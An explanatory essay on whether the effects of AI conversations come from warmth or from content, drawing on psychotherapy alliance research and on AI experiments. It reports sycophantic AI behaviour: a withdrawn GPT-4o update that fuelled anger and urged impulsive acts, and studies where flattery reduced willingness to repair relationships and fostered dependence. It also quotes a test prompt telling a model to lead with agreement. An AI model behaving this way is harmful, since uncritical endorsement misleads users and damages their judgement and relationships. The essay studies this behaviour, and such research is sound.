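# Does the relationship or the content drive the effects of AI conversations?

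## The question and the terms it needs

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for most of a century about why talking treatments work. Some credit the techniques specific to each school of therapy, while others credit what all the schools share, above all the bond between patient and therapist. A similar question now arises about conversations with AI: how far do their benefits and harms come from the relationship (how warm the AI seems and how attached the user becomes), and how far do they come from the content (the claims, questions, advice and endorsements in the AI's replies)? Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that a third of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose assistants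 such as ChatGPT, and only a few had used companion products, services sold or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company.

*From Alliance to Nexus* (Cadena, Walther and Brünahl, 2026) describes a user who has slept badly since a divorce, cannot focus at work and fears that everyone is getting sick of them. Suppose two assistants answer. One is kind but gives no advice, saying that this sounds exhausting, that anybody would struggle after such a loss, and that the user can come back and talk at any hour. The other gives a standard behavioural technique for insomnia in four flat sentences, telling the user to go to bed only when sleepy, get up if still awake after about twenty minutes, go back when sleepy, and rise at the same time every morning.

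The kind reply probably helps more tonight, but the flat one is more likely to help over a month, provided the user sticks to it through several unpleasant nights. A user who felt brushed off may well not. Cadena and colleagues think that purely supportive replies can comfort people but leave their problems essentially unchanged. They argue this from clinical theory, without trial evidence.

### Specific factors, common factors and the alliance

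Specific factors are ingredients unique to one therapy. *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) gives the example of cognitive restructuring, the part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in which patients learn to question their distorted thoughts. Exposure to a feared situation is another example. Common factors are ingredients all therapies share, such as the bond between patient and therapist, the therapist's empathy and the patient's expectation of getting better.

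Herbener and Damholdt do not take a side between specific and common factors. Different therapies tend to produce similar results, which counts against specific factors, but many of the studies lacked the statistical power to find a difference. The therapeutic relationship and positive expectations predict outcomes best, but few researchers have varied either one experimentally, so patients may come to like their therapists more because they are already improving. Even the psychologist Bruce Wampold's contextual model, the best-known common-factors theory, includes a role for techniques.

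Much of the evidence concerns the alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) extended the idea beyond psychoanalysis and defined it as agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and the development of bonds, a definition researchers still use. A psychoanalyst and patient might agree to work on an enduring core of thought and feeling, while a behaviour therapist would aim at particular acts. The psychoanalyst's patient has the task of saying whatever comes to mind, while the behaviour therapist's patient may have to count how often he asserts himself, and when. A therapist who hands over a form for that count builds a different kind of bond from one who talks about her own feelings, and Bordin did not assume that either bond was stronger.

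He predicted that the strength of the alliance, rather than its kind, would be the major factor in change. He also admitted that there was little direct evidence, all of it from psychoanalytically oriented therapy.

Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, whose short form has 12 statements, four for each of Bordin's three parts. WorldVistA's *WAI-SR* specification, from an open-source medical records system, includes "My therapist and I are working towards mutually agreed upon goals" for goals, "I believe the way we are working with my problem is correct" for tasks, and "I believe my therapist likes me" for the bond. Studies of chatbots often only replace "my therapist" with the chatbot's name. In *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?*, smokers rated "I feel that Roby appreciates me", where Roby is the chatbot.

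Two of the three parts, goals and tasks, concern content, meaning what the pair are trying to change and how. Only the four bond items are about liking, respect and care. The data also show this split. The version of the inventory in *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome*, a study of an online programme for depression, has one dimension for the bond and another for tasks and goals together. A finding that "the alliance" predicts recovery therefore doesn't show that warmth predicts it.

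It has not quite shown that good content does either, because the items measure the patient's opinion of the work, and a patient can firmly believe that a useless method is correct. The problem gets worse with AI. Cadena and colleagues argue that current chatbots mostly mirror the goals a user brings rather than reach agreement on them. A system that never objects could score high on eight of the 12 items without having contributed anything.

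### Four things that run together in AI

"Warm" can refer to at least four features of a chatbot's reply, and the sleepless user might see any combination of them.

| Feature | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Gentle or brisk wording, enthusiasm, acknowledgement of feelings | "That sounds like a very hard few months." |
| Claims to be a friend | Professed feelings or a personal stake in the user | "I was worried about you last night." |
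| Endorsement | Agreement with the user's views or actions | "You're right to stop answering your friends." |
| Information or technique | Facts, questions, advice, exercises | "If you are still awake after twenty minutes, get up." |

Tone and friendship claims belong to the relationship side of the question, while endorsement and information belong to the content side. A friendship claim is also an assertion, but it counts as relationship because it asserts a bond. Any of the four can affect perceived warmth, which is the user's impression of how caring and friendly the AI is.

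Kirk and colleagues use the term relationship-seeking AI for a model that acts like a would-be friend, with simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signals of investment in the user. Sycophancy, by contrast, means affirming the user's views or actions whether or not they merit it. It isn't limited to flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, also listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A sycophantic reply can even disagree with what the user literally wrote. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the flattering answer that they did not.

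A reply can fail in its manner without failing in what it endorses, and vice versa. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, includes the example of a user who leads a team and suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model might correctly answer that a missed deadline proves nothing about intent but ignore the user's frustration. Or it might acknowledge the frustration but agree, without evidence, that the colleague did it deliberately. *FIGS* scores the two failures on separate scales because a test that treated all sympathy as sycophancy would reward models for being cold.

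People reading a conversation do not fully separate these features. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026), 877 participants across three studies rated chatbot conversations. Their ratings revealed three related components of perceived sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters who saw more sycophancy also tended to see more empathy, so a user's report that an AI was "caring" is weak evidence about which feature produced that impression.

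Developers have three main ways to set these features. They can train the model further on examples of the replies they want. Character training uses this method to give a model stable traits, values and a manner of speaking. They can also write a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. Or they can alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

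To study tone, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote each reply in 3,667 message pairs to be warmer while keeping its content, then trained five models on the pairs, as described in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Users can also adjust tone through a ChatGPT setting that Engadget reported in December 2025 in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

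To vary the model's claims of friendship, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model. A multiplier from -1 to +1 set the direction and strength of the steering. They preferred this to a prompt partly because users can persuade a model to stop following its prompt. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

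A few lines of instruction can change how much a model endorses what the user says. One system prompt in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) instructs the model to lead with agreement and to treat pushback as a strong signal to move its position towards the user's. The information and techniques a model offers depend mostly on its training, though the maker of a therapy chatbot can add a treatment protocol through a prompt or a script.

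These controls can affect one another. Although Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher kept the content of their rewritten replies the same, the warmer models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when a user voiced a false belief. The steering vector had a similar side effect, raising the model's score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at a multiplier of -1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Kirk and colleagues used a narrower range, -1 to +1, in their main trials. An experimenter who tries to add warmth may well add endorsement too and, without checking for it, could attribute the effects of endorsement to warmth.

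In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by contrast, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI the same instructions on tone and varied only how each responded to the user's views. Differences between those groups are therefore much easier to attribute to content.

### What might change in the user

The question covers at least six outcomes. Momentary mood is how a person feels right after a conversation. Loneliness and symptoms such as those of depression and anxiety need to be measured over weeks with standard questionnaires. Beliefs include opinions on public questions and judgements about oneself, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. Actions, or at least intended ones, include apologising after a quarrel. Dependence is the hardest to identify. Its usual sign is attachment to the AI, which shows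 in distress at separation, reliance and a wish to return. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over, and at the end let them spend extra time saying goodbye if they wished.

Researchers often measure a seventh thing, feeling understood, which is the sense that the AI has grasped one's thoughts and feelings. It matters mainly as a possible route to the other six. It should be kept separate from attachment because, in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose while the feeling of being understood declined.

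The answer may differ across these outcomes. In that trial, relationship-seeking models raised momentary mood by about 2.5 percentage points compared with models steered away from relationship-seeking, but emotional health did not differ after four weeks. Cheng and colleagues found a sharper conflict between outcomes. People who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic AI rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, but they were about 10% less willing to repair their relationship with the other person.

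### Four terms for reading the trials

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their average. After three weeks in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. Dividing this 0.19-point gap by the standard deviation, which was a little under one point, gives a d of 0.20. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average user of the sycophantic AI was more satisfied than roughly 42% of the neutral group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

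A correlation, r, runs from -1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures move together. Its square is the share of variance they have in common. Kirk and colleagues report a correlation of 0.39 between emotional health and social health, so the two share about 15% of their variance (0.39² ≈ 0.15).

A mediator is a variable through which a cause is thought to produce its effect. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic AI in the same three-week trial narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family by 0.37 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood accounted for 0.22 of those points, or 59%. They also attribute 48% to perceived helpfulness and 34% to good mood. The three shares add up to 141%, so the routes must overlap. Because nobody randomly assigned participants to feel understood, the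 mediation results suggest a mechanism but don't establish one.

An active control is a comparison group that gets a plausible alternative activity instead of nothing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, half the participants talked to the AI about emotional and personal matters, and the other half, the active control, debated UK policy with it. After a month, the emotional-talk group had slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations. Its emotional health was about the same as that of people who had spoken to the AI only once (a difference of 0.01), although that comparison was not randomised. Emotional conversations can therefore appear to have no effect or to be slightly worse than the alternative, depending on the control.

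### Three positions

The relationship view is that conversations with AI help or harm people mainly through the bond, so most plausible content would work about as well if delivered with the same care. The content view is that the effects come mainly from what the AI asserts, advises and endorses, and that warmth does little beyond making the conversation pleasant. The third view is that the effect of warmth depends on the content it accompanies, so neither the bond nor the content explains the effects alone. Researchers can test this in one experiment by combining each of two manners with each of two kinds of content. Bordin had already suggested something similar about human therapists. He was convinced that how well a task works depends on how vividly the therapist can connect it to the patient's own sense of what is wrong.

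## The case for the relationship

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that very different schools of psychotherapy all seemed to help their patients. He compared this to the race in *Alice in Wonderland*, after which the Dodo announces that "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes". If therapies with incompatible theories succeed about equally often, their success probably doesn't come from the theories. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (Giotakos, 2025) lists some of the shared ingredients Rosenzweig proposed instead: psychological interpretation, catharsis and the therapist's personality. Only the therapist's personality is clearly about the relationship, so even the earliest version of the argument was not based on the relationship alone.

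Lester Luborsky and two colleagues reviewed the research in 1975, found that the therapies had generally equivalent results, and declared that the Dodo was right. Psychologists have called this the dodo bird verdict ever since. Many specialists in particular techniques found it hard to believe. In 1980, the critics Rachman and Wilson argued that anyone who accepted the verdict should tell patients to seek any therapy, whatever their problem, and doubted that even its strongest advocates did so.

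### Comparing therapies directly

A 1977 meta-analysis by Smith and Glass, which statistically combined the results of many studies, found "negligible differences" between types of psychotherapy. But much of their evidence came from studies that tested different therapies separately, so a therapy could look better just because its researchers had chosen easier patients or a more sensitive questionnaire.

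In *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies*, Wampold, Mondin and colleagues (1997) therefore used only trials that compared two or more therapies directly. They searched six journals from 1970 to 1995 and kept only "bona fide" therapies, meaning those seriously intended to work. A therapist with at least a master's degree had to meet the patient, develop a relationship and tailor the treatment. The treatment also needed a professional basis, such as a manual or a link to an established approach. These criteria excluded the weak imitation therapies that researchers sometimes use as controls.

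Pooling these trials was difficult because there is no natural way to decide which results count as positive and which as negative when, for example, one trial compares CBT with psychodynamic therapy and another compares two kinds of exposure. Wampold and colleagues therefore gave each difference a plus or minus sign at random and looked at the spread instead of the average. If therapies really differ, the results should spread more widely around zero than chance alone would produce.

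They measured the scatter by squaring each of 277 differences, dividing it by the variance that sampling error would produce, and adding up the results. Chance alone would give a total of about 276. The actual total was 241, so there was no sign of real differences between the therapies. They also calculated an upper limit by treating every difference as positive. The average was then about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect and must be an overestimate, because even when two therapies work equally well, one will usually come out slightly ahead by luck.

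Two further checks supported the same conclusion. If technique matters, two very different therapies should differ more in their outcomes than two similar ones, but similarity ratings by six senior psychologists did not predict the size of the difference. Later studies also did not find larger differences than earlier ones, although they should have if better research methods were gradually uncovering them.

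Individual trials sometimes find that one therapy works clearly better than another. In one, 3% of couples had divorced four years after insight-oriented marital therapy, compared with 38% after behavioural marital therapy. The psychologist Neil Jacobson replied that the insight therapists had been free to use sensitive, nonspecific methods that the behavioural manual didn't mention. This defence of behavioural therapy concedes that common factors can have a very large effect on divorce.

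The 1997 result is strong evidence that, on average, the choice between serious therapies matters little. It is weaker evidence that the relationship matters, because every therapy in the analysis included one. Wampold and colleagues excluded treatments that consisted only of tape-recorded instructions, so they could not show how well a technique works without a therapist.

### A recent trial

The pattern still appears in new trials. In *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Çınaroğlu, Yılmazer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 adults in Istanbul with generalised anxiety disorder (chronic, excessive worry) to psychoanalytic therapy, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or a waiting list. Each therapy consisted of 12 weekly online sessions. The CBT patients learned to question anxious thoughts and practised exercises between sessions,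 while the psychoanalytic patients explored unconscious conflicts and recurring patterns in their relationships.

On an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, the average fell from 28.4 to 12.1 with CBT, from 27.9 to 13.4 with psychoanalytic therapy, and from 27.6 to 25.9 on the waiting list. Both therapies therefore had very large effects compared with waiting (d of about 2.1 and 1.9), while the difference between them was only 0.21, in favour of CBT. Patients also rated the alliance almost identically, at 5.87 out of 7 for CBT and 5.92 for psychoanalytic therapy.

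A common-factors theorist would expect this result, but the trial was too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, ran from 0.43 in favour of psychoanalytic therapy to 0.86 in favour of CBT. By the usual standards, a trial needs nearly 400 patients per group to detect a difference of 0.2 reliably, and this one had 20. Çınaroğlu and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence of equivalence. They delivered the treatments themselves and did not measure worry separately, although an earlier trial had found CBT superior on that measure. They also did not test whether patients with better alliances improved more.

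### How strongly the alliance predicts recovery

If technique explains little, proponents still need evidence that something else explains more, and their main candidate is the alliance. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), the largest meta-analysis, combined 295 independent samples totaling more than 30,000 patients in face-to-face therapy and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and treatment outcome.

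The correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome can look small or moderate, depending on how it is expressed. Squaring it gives 0.077, so the two share about 8% of their variance. Converting it to an effect size with the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) gives 0.556/0.961, or 0.58, which is a medium effect. This conversion treats the correlation as a comparison between equal numbers of patients with strong and weak alliances. If both measures follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the rest.

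The correlation was also similar across therapies. It ranged from 0.20 in CBT to 0.28 in interpersonal therapy, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. It was nearly as high when outside observers rated the alliance (0.22) as when patients did (0.25), which suggests that it doesn't arise only because patients who feel better answer every questionnaire more positively. The correlation was lower for substance use disorders (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15).

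Early improvement may still account for part of the correlation, which was higher when researchers measured the alliance near the end of therapy (0.30) than in the first five sessions (0.22). Proponents reply that in several session-by-session studies, changes in a patient's alliance came before changes in symptoms. Warmth can't account for all of the 8%, since the alliance also includes agreement on goals and tasks.

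*Healing in a Social Context* (Wampold, 2021) also cites correlations between narrower qualities and therapy outcomes. Converted into effect sizes, these are 0.58 for the therapist's empathy, 0.46 for genuineness and 0.80 for the "real relationship", the personal relationship between therapist and patient. These qualities are closer to what most people mean by a good relationship, but the evidence for them is still correlational.

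He puts particular weight on differences between practitioners. In a large American trial of treatments for depression, psychiatrists gave patients either an antidepressant or a placebo, along with weekly supportive meetings. Whether patients got the drug or the placebo explained about 3% of the variation in outcomes, while which psychiatrist they saw explained about 9%. The psychiatrists did not know who had the real drug, so the differences between them presumably came from how they dealt with patients.

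The best predictor of a therapist's results is how well they respond to recordings of difficult patients. Researchers score these responses for skills that include warmth and empathy, but also verbal fluency, persuasiveness and the ability to convey hope. A therapist's age, experience and school of therapy don't reliably predict better results.

### Wampold's contextual model

Wampold proposed the contextual model to explain this. It describes psychotherapy as a form of social healing. According to *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, the rival medical model describes psychotherapy as a technical intervention made up of procedures specific to each school of therapy.

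Therapy begins with an initial bond. People form impressions of one another within about a tenth of a second, according to Wampold's *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?* (2015). A new patient has to decide whether the therapist is trustworthy and competent and will make the effort to understand them. This decision matters because, as Giotakos notes, more patients quit after the first session than at any other point. Once there is enough trust, therapy can help through three pathways.

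One is the real relationship, in which the patient spends time with an empathic person and can disclose something shameful, such as an affair, without the risk of losing that person. This should be good for anyone's health, especially if their other relationships are poor or chaotic.

Another is expectation. The therapist explains what is wrong and what will help, and the patient comes to believe that the problem can be solved. The explanation has to be convincing and the treatment has to fit it, but in this model the explanation does not have to be scientifically correct.

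The remaining pathway is that therapy gets patients to do things that are good for them, such as facing what they avoid, thinking less harshly about themselves or repairing a friendship. Different schools recommend different actions, but many of those actions are healthy, so the schools get similar results.

On the contextual model, techniques are therefore essential because they give the patient something to believe in and something to do, but no particular technique is necessary. For the user from the previous section who has slept badly since a divorce, the content view implies that getting out of bed after 20 minutes awake works because it changes how the user sleeps, and that an equally convincing routine without that effect would fail. On the contextual model, several other routines should work about as well, as long as the user trusts whoever suggests them, finds the reasoning plausible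 and carries out some healthy activity.

Why should a relationship have such power? Wampold, in *Humanism as a Common Factor in Psychotherapy*, traces it to evolved human characteristics, including the need to make sense of the world and the tendency to influence one another by social means. In his 2021 review, Wampold suggests four more specific mechanisms:

- Patients who get on with a clinician may follow the treatment more faithfully. The risk that patients will not is almost 20% greater when a doctor communicates poorly.
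- A caring clinician may relieve loneliness. The bond predicts outcomes best among patients with little social support.
- People tend to believe explanations from someone they trust, which strengthens expectation.
- The presence of someone close can calm a distressed person. In one experiment, women under stress were less aroused when they held their husband's hand than when they held a stranger's.

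He concedes that the studies he reviews did not test these mechanisms. The first mechanism is also closer to the view that neither the relationship nor the content can be credited alone, because the relationship would help partly by getting people to use an effective technique.

### Experiments on the relationship

Deliberately varying the relationship would provide better evidence, but this is nearly impossible in psychotherapy because researchers cannot ethically tell therapists to withhold empathy from distressed patients. One alternative is to use understanding listeners who have no professional training.

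In a well-known experiment published in 1979, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley compared experienced psychotherapists with college professors chosen for their ability to form understanding relationships. The therapists treated 15 college students who were mostly depressed or anxious, and the professors treated a comparable group. The professors' patients improved as much on average as the therapists' patients did.

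This result is evidence against the view that technique produces most of therapy's benefit. But the study had so few patients that it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the professionals, and both groups did only slightly better than the controls. The professors also presumably asked sensible questions and gave sensible advice, so the experiment removed training in therapy but not content.

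Researchers can also vary the relationship around a treatment with no active ingredient. *Components of placebo effect* (Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues, 2008) studied 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome (IBS), a chronic disorder that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits. Some went on a waiting list. The others had sham acupuncture twice a week for three weeks, with needles that retract into the handle and only seem to pierce the skin.

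Half of the patients given sham acupuncture met a practitioner who spent less than five minutes on introductions, said that conversation was not allowed because this was a scientific study, placed the needles and left. The other half began with a 45-minute conversation. The practitioner asked about their symptoms, their lives and what they thought their illness meant, listened actively, and said things like "I can understand how difficult IBS must be for you". The practitioner also expressed confidence in the treatment, but was not allowed to offer education, relaxation training or CBT. The same four acupuncturists treated both groups.

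| Result after three weeks | Waiting list | Sham acupuncture, limited contact | Sham acupuncture, warm contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate relief of symptoms | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Average rating of change (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Reduction in symptom severity (500-point scale) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Gain in quality of life (100-point scale) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

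Warm contact beat limited contact on every measure. The gap on the seven-point rating was 0.7, about half a standard deviation. Limited contact did not differ significantly from the waiting list on symptom severity or quality of life. Patients were assigned at random and the needles were fake in both contact groups, so neither reverse causation nor an effective technique can explain the difference between those groups.

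It is less clear which part of the relationship was responsible. The warm group got at least nine times as much of the practitioner's time at the first visit and was assured that the treatment was valuable. *When Your Doctor "Gets It" and "Gets You"* notes that the longer interaction conveyed competence as well as warmth. The questions about the illness were also content, in the sense used here. The practitioner in the comparison group was unusually silent, so the gap between a warm clinician and an ordinary polite one could be much smaller.

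An experiment by Howe and colleagues, which Wampold describes, varied two of these elements separately. A doctor pricked volunteers' skin with histamine, which causes an itchy swelling, and then applied an inactive cream that was supposed to reduce it. The doctor acted either warmly or coolly, and either competently or clumsily. The swelling shrank fastest with the warm, competent doctor, slowest with the cool, clumsy one, and at rates in between for the other two combinations. Warmth therefore seems to have its own effect, which was found here in a physical measurement rather than in the patient's opinion.

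Effects in ordinary medicine look much smaller. Wampold also cites a meta-analysis of 13 randomised trials that altered the relationship between patients and clinicians, in which the average benefit to health was only 0.11 standard deviations. Most of those trials were not designed mainly to test the relationship, but the figure is a useful check on the much larger one for sham acupuncture. Warmth may matter most when the outcome is how a patient feels and the patient is not also receiving a powerful treatment.

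### Extending the argument to AI

Giotakos argues that common factors are the main reason that human therapies succeed and that none is clearly superior. He adds that AI therapy programs already use some of these factors, and should become more effective if developers build in more empathy, clearer shared goals and stronger expectations of improvement.

He doesn't support this with a trial that varied those ingredients. Much of his evidence is that users like the programs. In several studies, roughly 60% to 90% found them useful and encouraging. One of the larger analyses he cites even supports the opposite view. Patients in online CBT were more likely to improve when more of the session was spent on cognitive and behavioural techniques, and too much talk unrelated to treatment could be harmful.

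Proponents can also cite internet therapy. Across 23 studies, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome, nearly identical to that in face-to-face therapy, so the correlation evidently doesn't depend on meeting in person. But the alliance in internet therapy is generally with a human therapist, even if contact is minimal, and a patient who gets two encouraging messages a week knows that a person wrote them. Chatbot users also fill in alliance questionnaires, but that alone doesn't show that the bond helps them.

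The three pathways don't transfer equally well to AI. Expectation should transfer well, since even written information can produce a placebo effect without any relationship. An AI can also suggest healthy actions, though getting people to carry them out may be harder. It is less clear that the real relationship can transfer, because it depends on two people being genuine with each other, and an AI can't offer physical contact. A proponent could answer that only the patient's perception matters. If so, an AI that seems to care could have much of the same effect, whether or not it actually cares.

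If the relationship view does hold for AI, it makes several predictions that researchers can test.

The most basic prediction is that warmth should help whatever the technique. If an experiment tests a warmer and a cooler manner with each of two kinds of content, the warmer one should do better with both. The nearest human equivalent is a study of chronic low back pain by Fuentes and colleagues, also described by Wampold. Patients received either real or sham electrical therapy from a physical therapist who was either attentive and empathic or said little and left the room. Patients did better when the therapist was attentive, whether the treatment was real or sham.

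Different techniques should also work about equally well if the AI delivers them with the same warmth and conviction. A CBT chatbot and a psychodynamic one should differ by no more than about 0.2 standard deviations, the upper limit that Wampold and colleagues found for human therapies. This prediction applies only to serious techniques. The contextual model does not predict that a chatbot offering only sympathy will match one that also gives users a convincing explanation and something to do, so the model would not be refuted if the sympathy-only chatbot did worse.

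If the bond works partly by relieving loneliness, isolated users should benefit most. The benefits might also show up more in general wellbeing than in particular symptoms. The published averages from the sham acupuncture trial don't support this second idea. The gap between warm and limited contact, divided by the standard deviation, is about 0.44 for quality of life and 0.51 for symptom severity. Wampold thinks the trial does support the idea, because he takes its largest effect to be on quality of life.

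Finally, if AI models differ in interpersonal skill as much as therapists do, the choice of model should matter more than the choice of therapy. The results of two models following the same CBT protocol could then differ more than the results of one model following two different protocols.

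## The case for specific content

Defenders of specific techniques can accept that patients who get on well with their therapists recover more often, but they dispute the reason. They think a treatment works by interfering with whatever keeps the disorder going. A person with panic disorder, for example, may mistake a racing heart for a heart attack and avoid stairs, coffee and crowded shops, so they never learn that the racing is harmless. In exposure therapy, they deliberately bring on the sensation and wait for it to pass. A kind therapist can make this easier to face, but the patient learns from feeling the racing pass without harm, and should learn much the same from a brusque therapist or a book.

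*Is the Alliance Really Therapeutic?* (Zilcha-Mano, 2017) describes two alternatives to the idea that the alliance predicts recovery because it heals by itself. The alliance could be a by-product of treatment that is already working, or a general condition that allows the effective ingredients to work. For years, people on opposite sides of this dispute cited the same correlation between alliance and recovery as proof.

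### Improvement may come first

A patient who is sleeping better after three sessions will probably think more highly of the therapist, and will probably also be in better shape at the end of treatment. Suppose, to use invented figures, that early improvement correlates 0.4 with the alliance and 0.6 with the final outcome. Even if the alliance had no effect whatsoever, it would then correlate with the outcome at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is most of the 0.28 found in face-to-face therapy. The partial correlation, meaning what remains between two measures after removing the part that a third explains, would be

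(0.28 − 0.24) / √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.04 / 0.733 ≈ 0.055

The alliance would account for about 0.3% of the variance in outcomes instead of 8%.

The result depends heavily on the correlations used. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which early response correlated 0.40 with the final outcome. With 0.4 in place of 0.6, early improvement produces a correlation of only 0.16, and the partial correlation rises to 0.14, about half the original. So early improvement could explain nearly all of the link or only part of it, and finding out requires measuring alliance and symptoms repeatedly in the same patients.

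*Does Alliance Predict Symptoms Throughout Treatment* (Zilcha-Mano, Dinger and colleagues, 2014) tracked alliance and depression in 149 depressed patients over 16 weeks. Some had psychotherapy, while others took an antidepressant or a placebo and had supportive meetings in which clinicians could offer warmth but no formal techniques. Among patients who were equally depressed at one assessment, those with the better alliance were less depressed at the next. Depression did not predict the later alliance. If the relationship drives improvement, a better alliance should come before lower depression, as it did in all three groups. But the effect was small. Each extra point on the alliance questionnaire was associated with a score 0.05 points lower on a depression scale that runs to 52.

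Falkenström, Granström and Holmqvist (2013), in *Therapeutic Alliance Predicts Symptomatic Improvement Session by Session*, studied 646 primary care patients in very brief treatment. They found that a better alliance predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, but symptoms also predicted the later alliance.

The largest analysis, by Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, used session-by-session data on 5,350 patients from 17 studies in nine countries. They compared each patient with themselves, testing whether a better alliance than usual in one session was followed by lower symptoms than usual at the start of the next. This design rules out one alternative explanation, that easy-going or less severely ill people both like their therapists and recover well, since those traits stay roughly constant from week to week.

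Symptoms were indeed lower, but only slightly. When a patient's alliance rating rose by one standard deviation, measured against that patient's own variation, symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower, after controlling for earlier symptoms. In the other direction, patients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual rated the alliance lower afterwards, with a coefficient of 0.148. Flückiger and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures because patients rated the alliance about 50 minutes after reporting symptoms, but didn't report symptoms again until about a week later. They describe an upward spiral in which a better alliance and fewer symptoms reinforce each other.

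In the same 17 datasets, the correlation between early alliance and final symptoms was 0.27, or 0.22 after adjusting for how ill patients were at the start. The figure of 0.065 is on a different scale because it describes what follows one good session rather than a whole treatment, and small weekly gains may add up. The studies therefore rule out the claim that the alliance only ever follows improvement, but they don't show that it causes anything close to the 8% of variance it shares with outcomes.

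The link from alliance to later symptoms was weaker in people with more severe symptoms, falling to roughly 0.04 for those one standard deviation worse than average. This suggests that a good bond may do little to help the most distressed patients.

Content can also raise scores on the alliance questionnaire. If a therapist teaches an exercise that obviously suits the patient's problem, the patient will agree more strongly that they are working on the problem in the right way, and may feel better a week later because of the exercise. The alliance score then rises before symptoms fall, as the relationship view predicts, even though the exercise caused both changes.

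Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) suggests that a good relationship with a therapist may help by getting patients to do the specific work of treatment. The standard treatment is exposure, in which patients face what they fear without performing their rituals. According to the review *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, three of eight studies found that the benefit of the alliance between patient and therapist was fully explained by whether patients did their exposure tasks, although two of the three had overlapping samples. The recent studies that measured alliance and symptoms most frequently found that the alliance had no effect on symptoms.

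The alliance also seems to matter little in some other treatments that confront a fear directly. In *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy*, a study of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), patients' alliance ratings were almost unrelated to their symptoms at the same session (r = −0.08). In *Internet-Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder*, 43% of treated participants no longer had the disorder afterwards, compared with 6% of controls. Patients' alliance ratings did not significantly predict who did well, but at most 34 people rated the alliance in any week, so even a correlation of 0.28 would usually not have been statistically significant.

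### When one person fills in both questionnaires

Patients usually rate both the alliance and their own symptoms, which can create a correlation without either affecting the other. Some people rate everything generously, and anyone in a good mood may do so for a day. If this tendency correlates 0.5 with each rating, it will produce a correlation of 0.25 between them (0.5 × 0.5).

Such correlations can be high. In *Patients' perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality* (Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues, 2024), 700 American therapy patients rated the alliance in their most recent session and, at the same time, how helpful, valuable and satisfying the session had been. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, so they shared 55% of their variance, about seven times as much as alliance and outcome share in the main meta-analysis.

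Not all of this is bias, since both questionnaires were about the same hour and a patient who felt respected has a good reason to call that hour valuable. Patients can also be satisfied with a session without recovering. A researcher who treated these ratings as measures of outcome would still greatly overestimate what the relationship achieves. The same warning applies to studies in which chatbot users rate both how much they like the chatbot and how much it helped.

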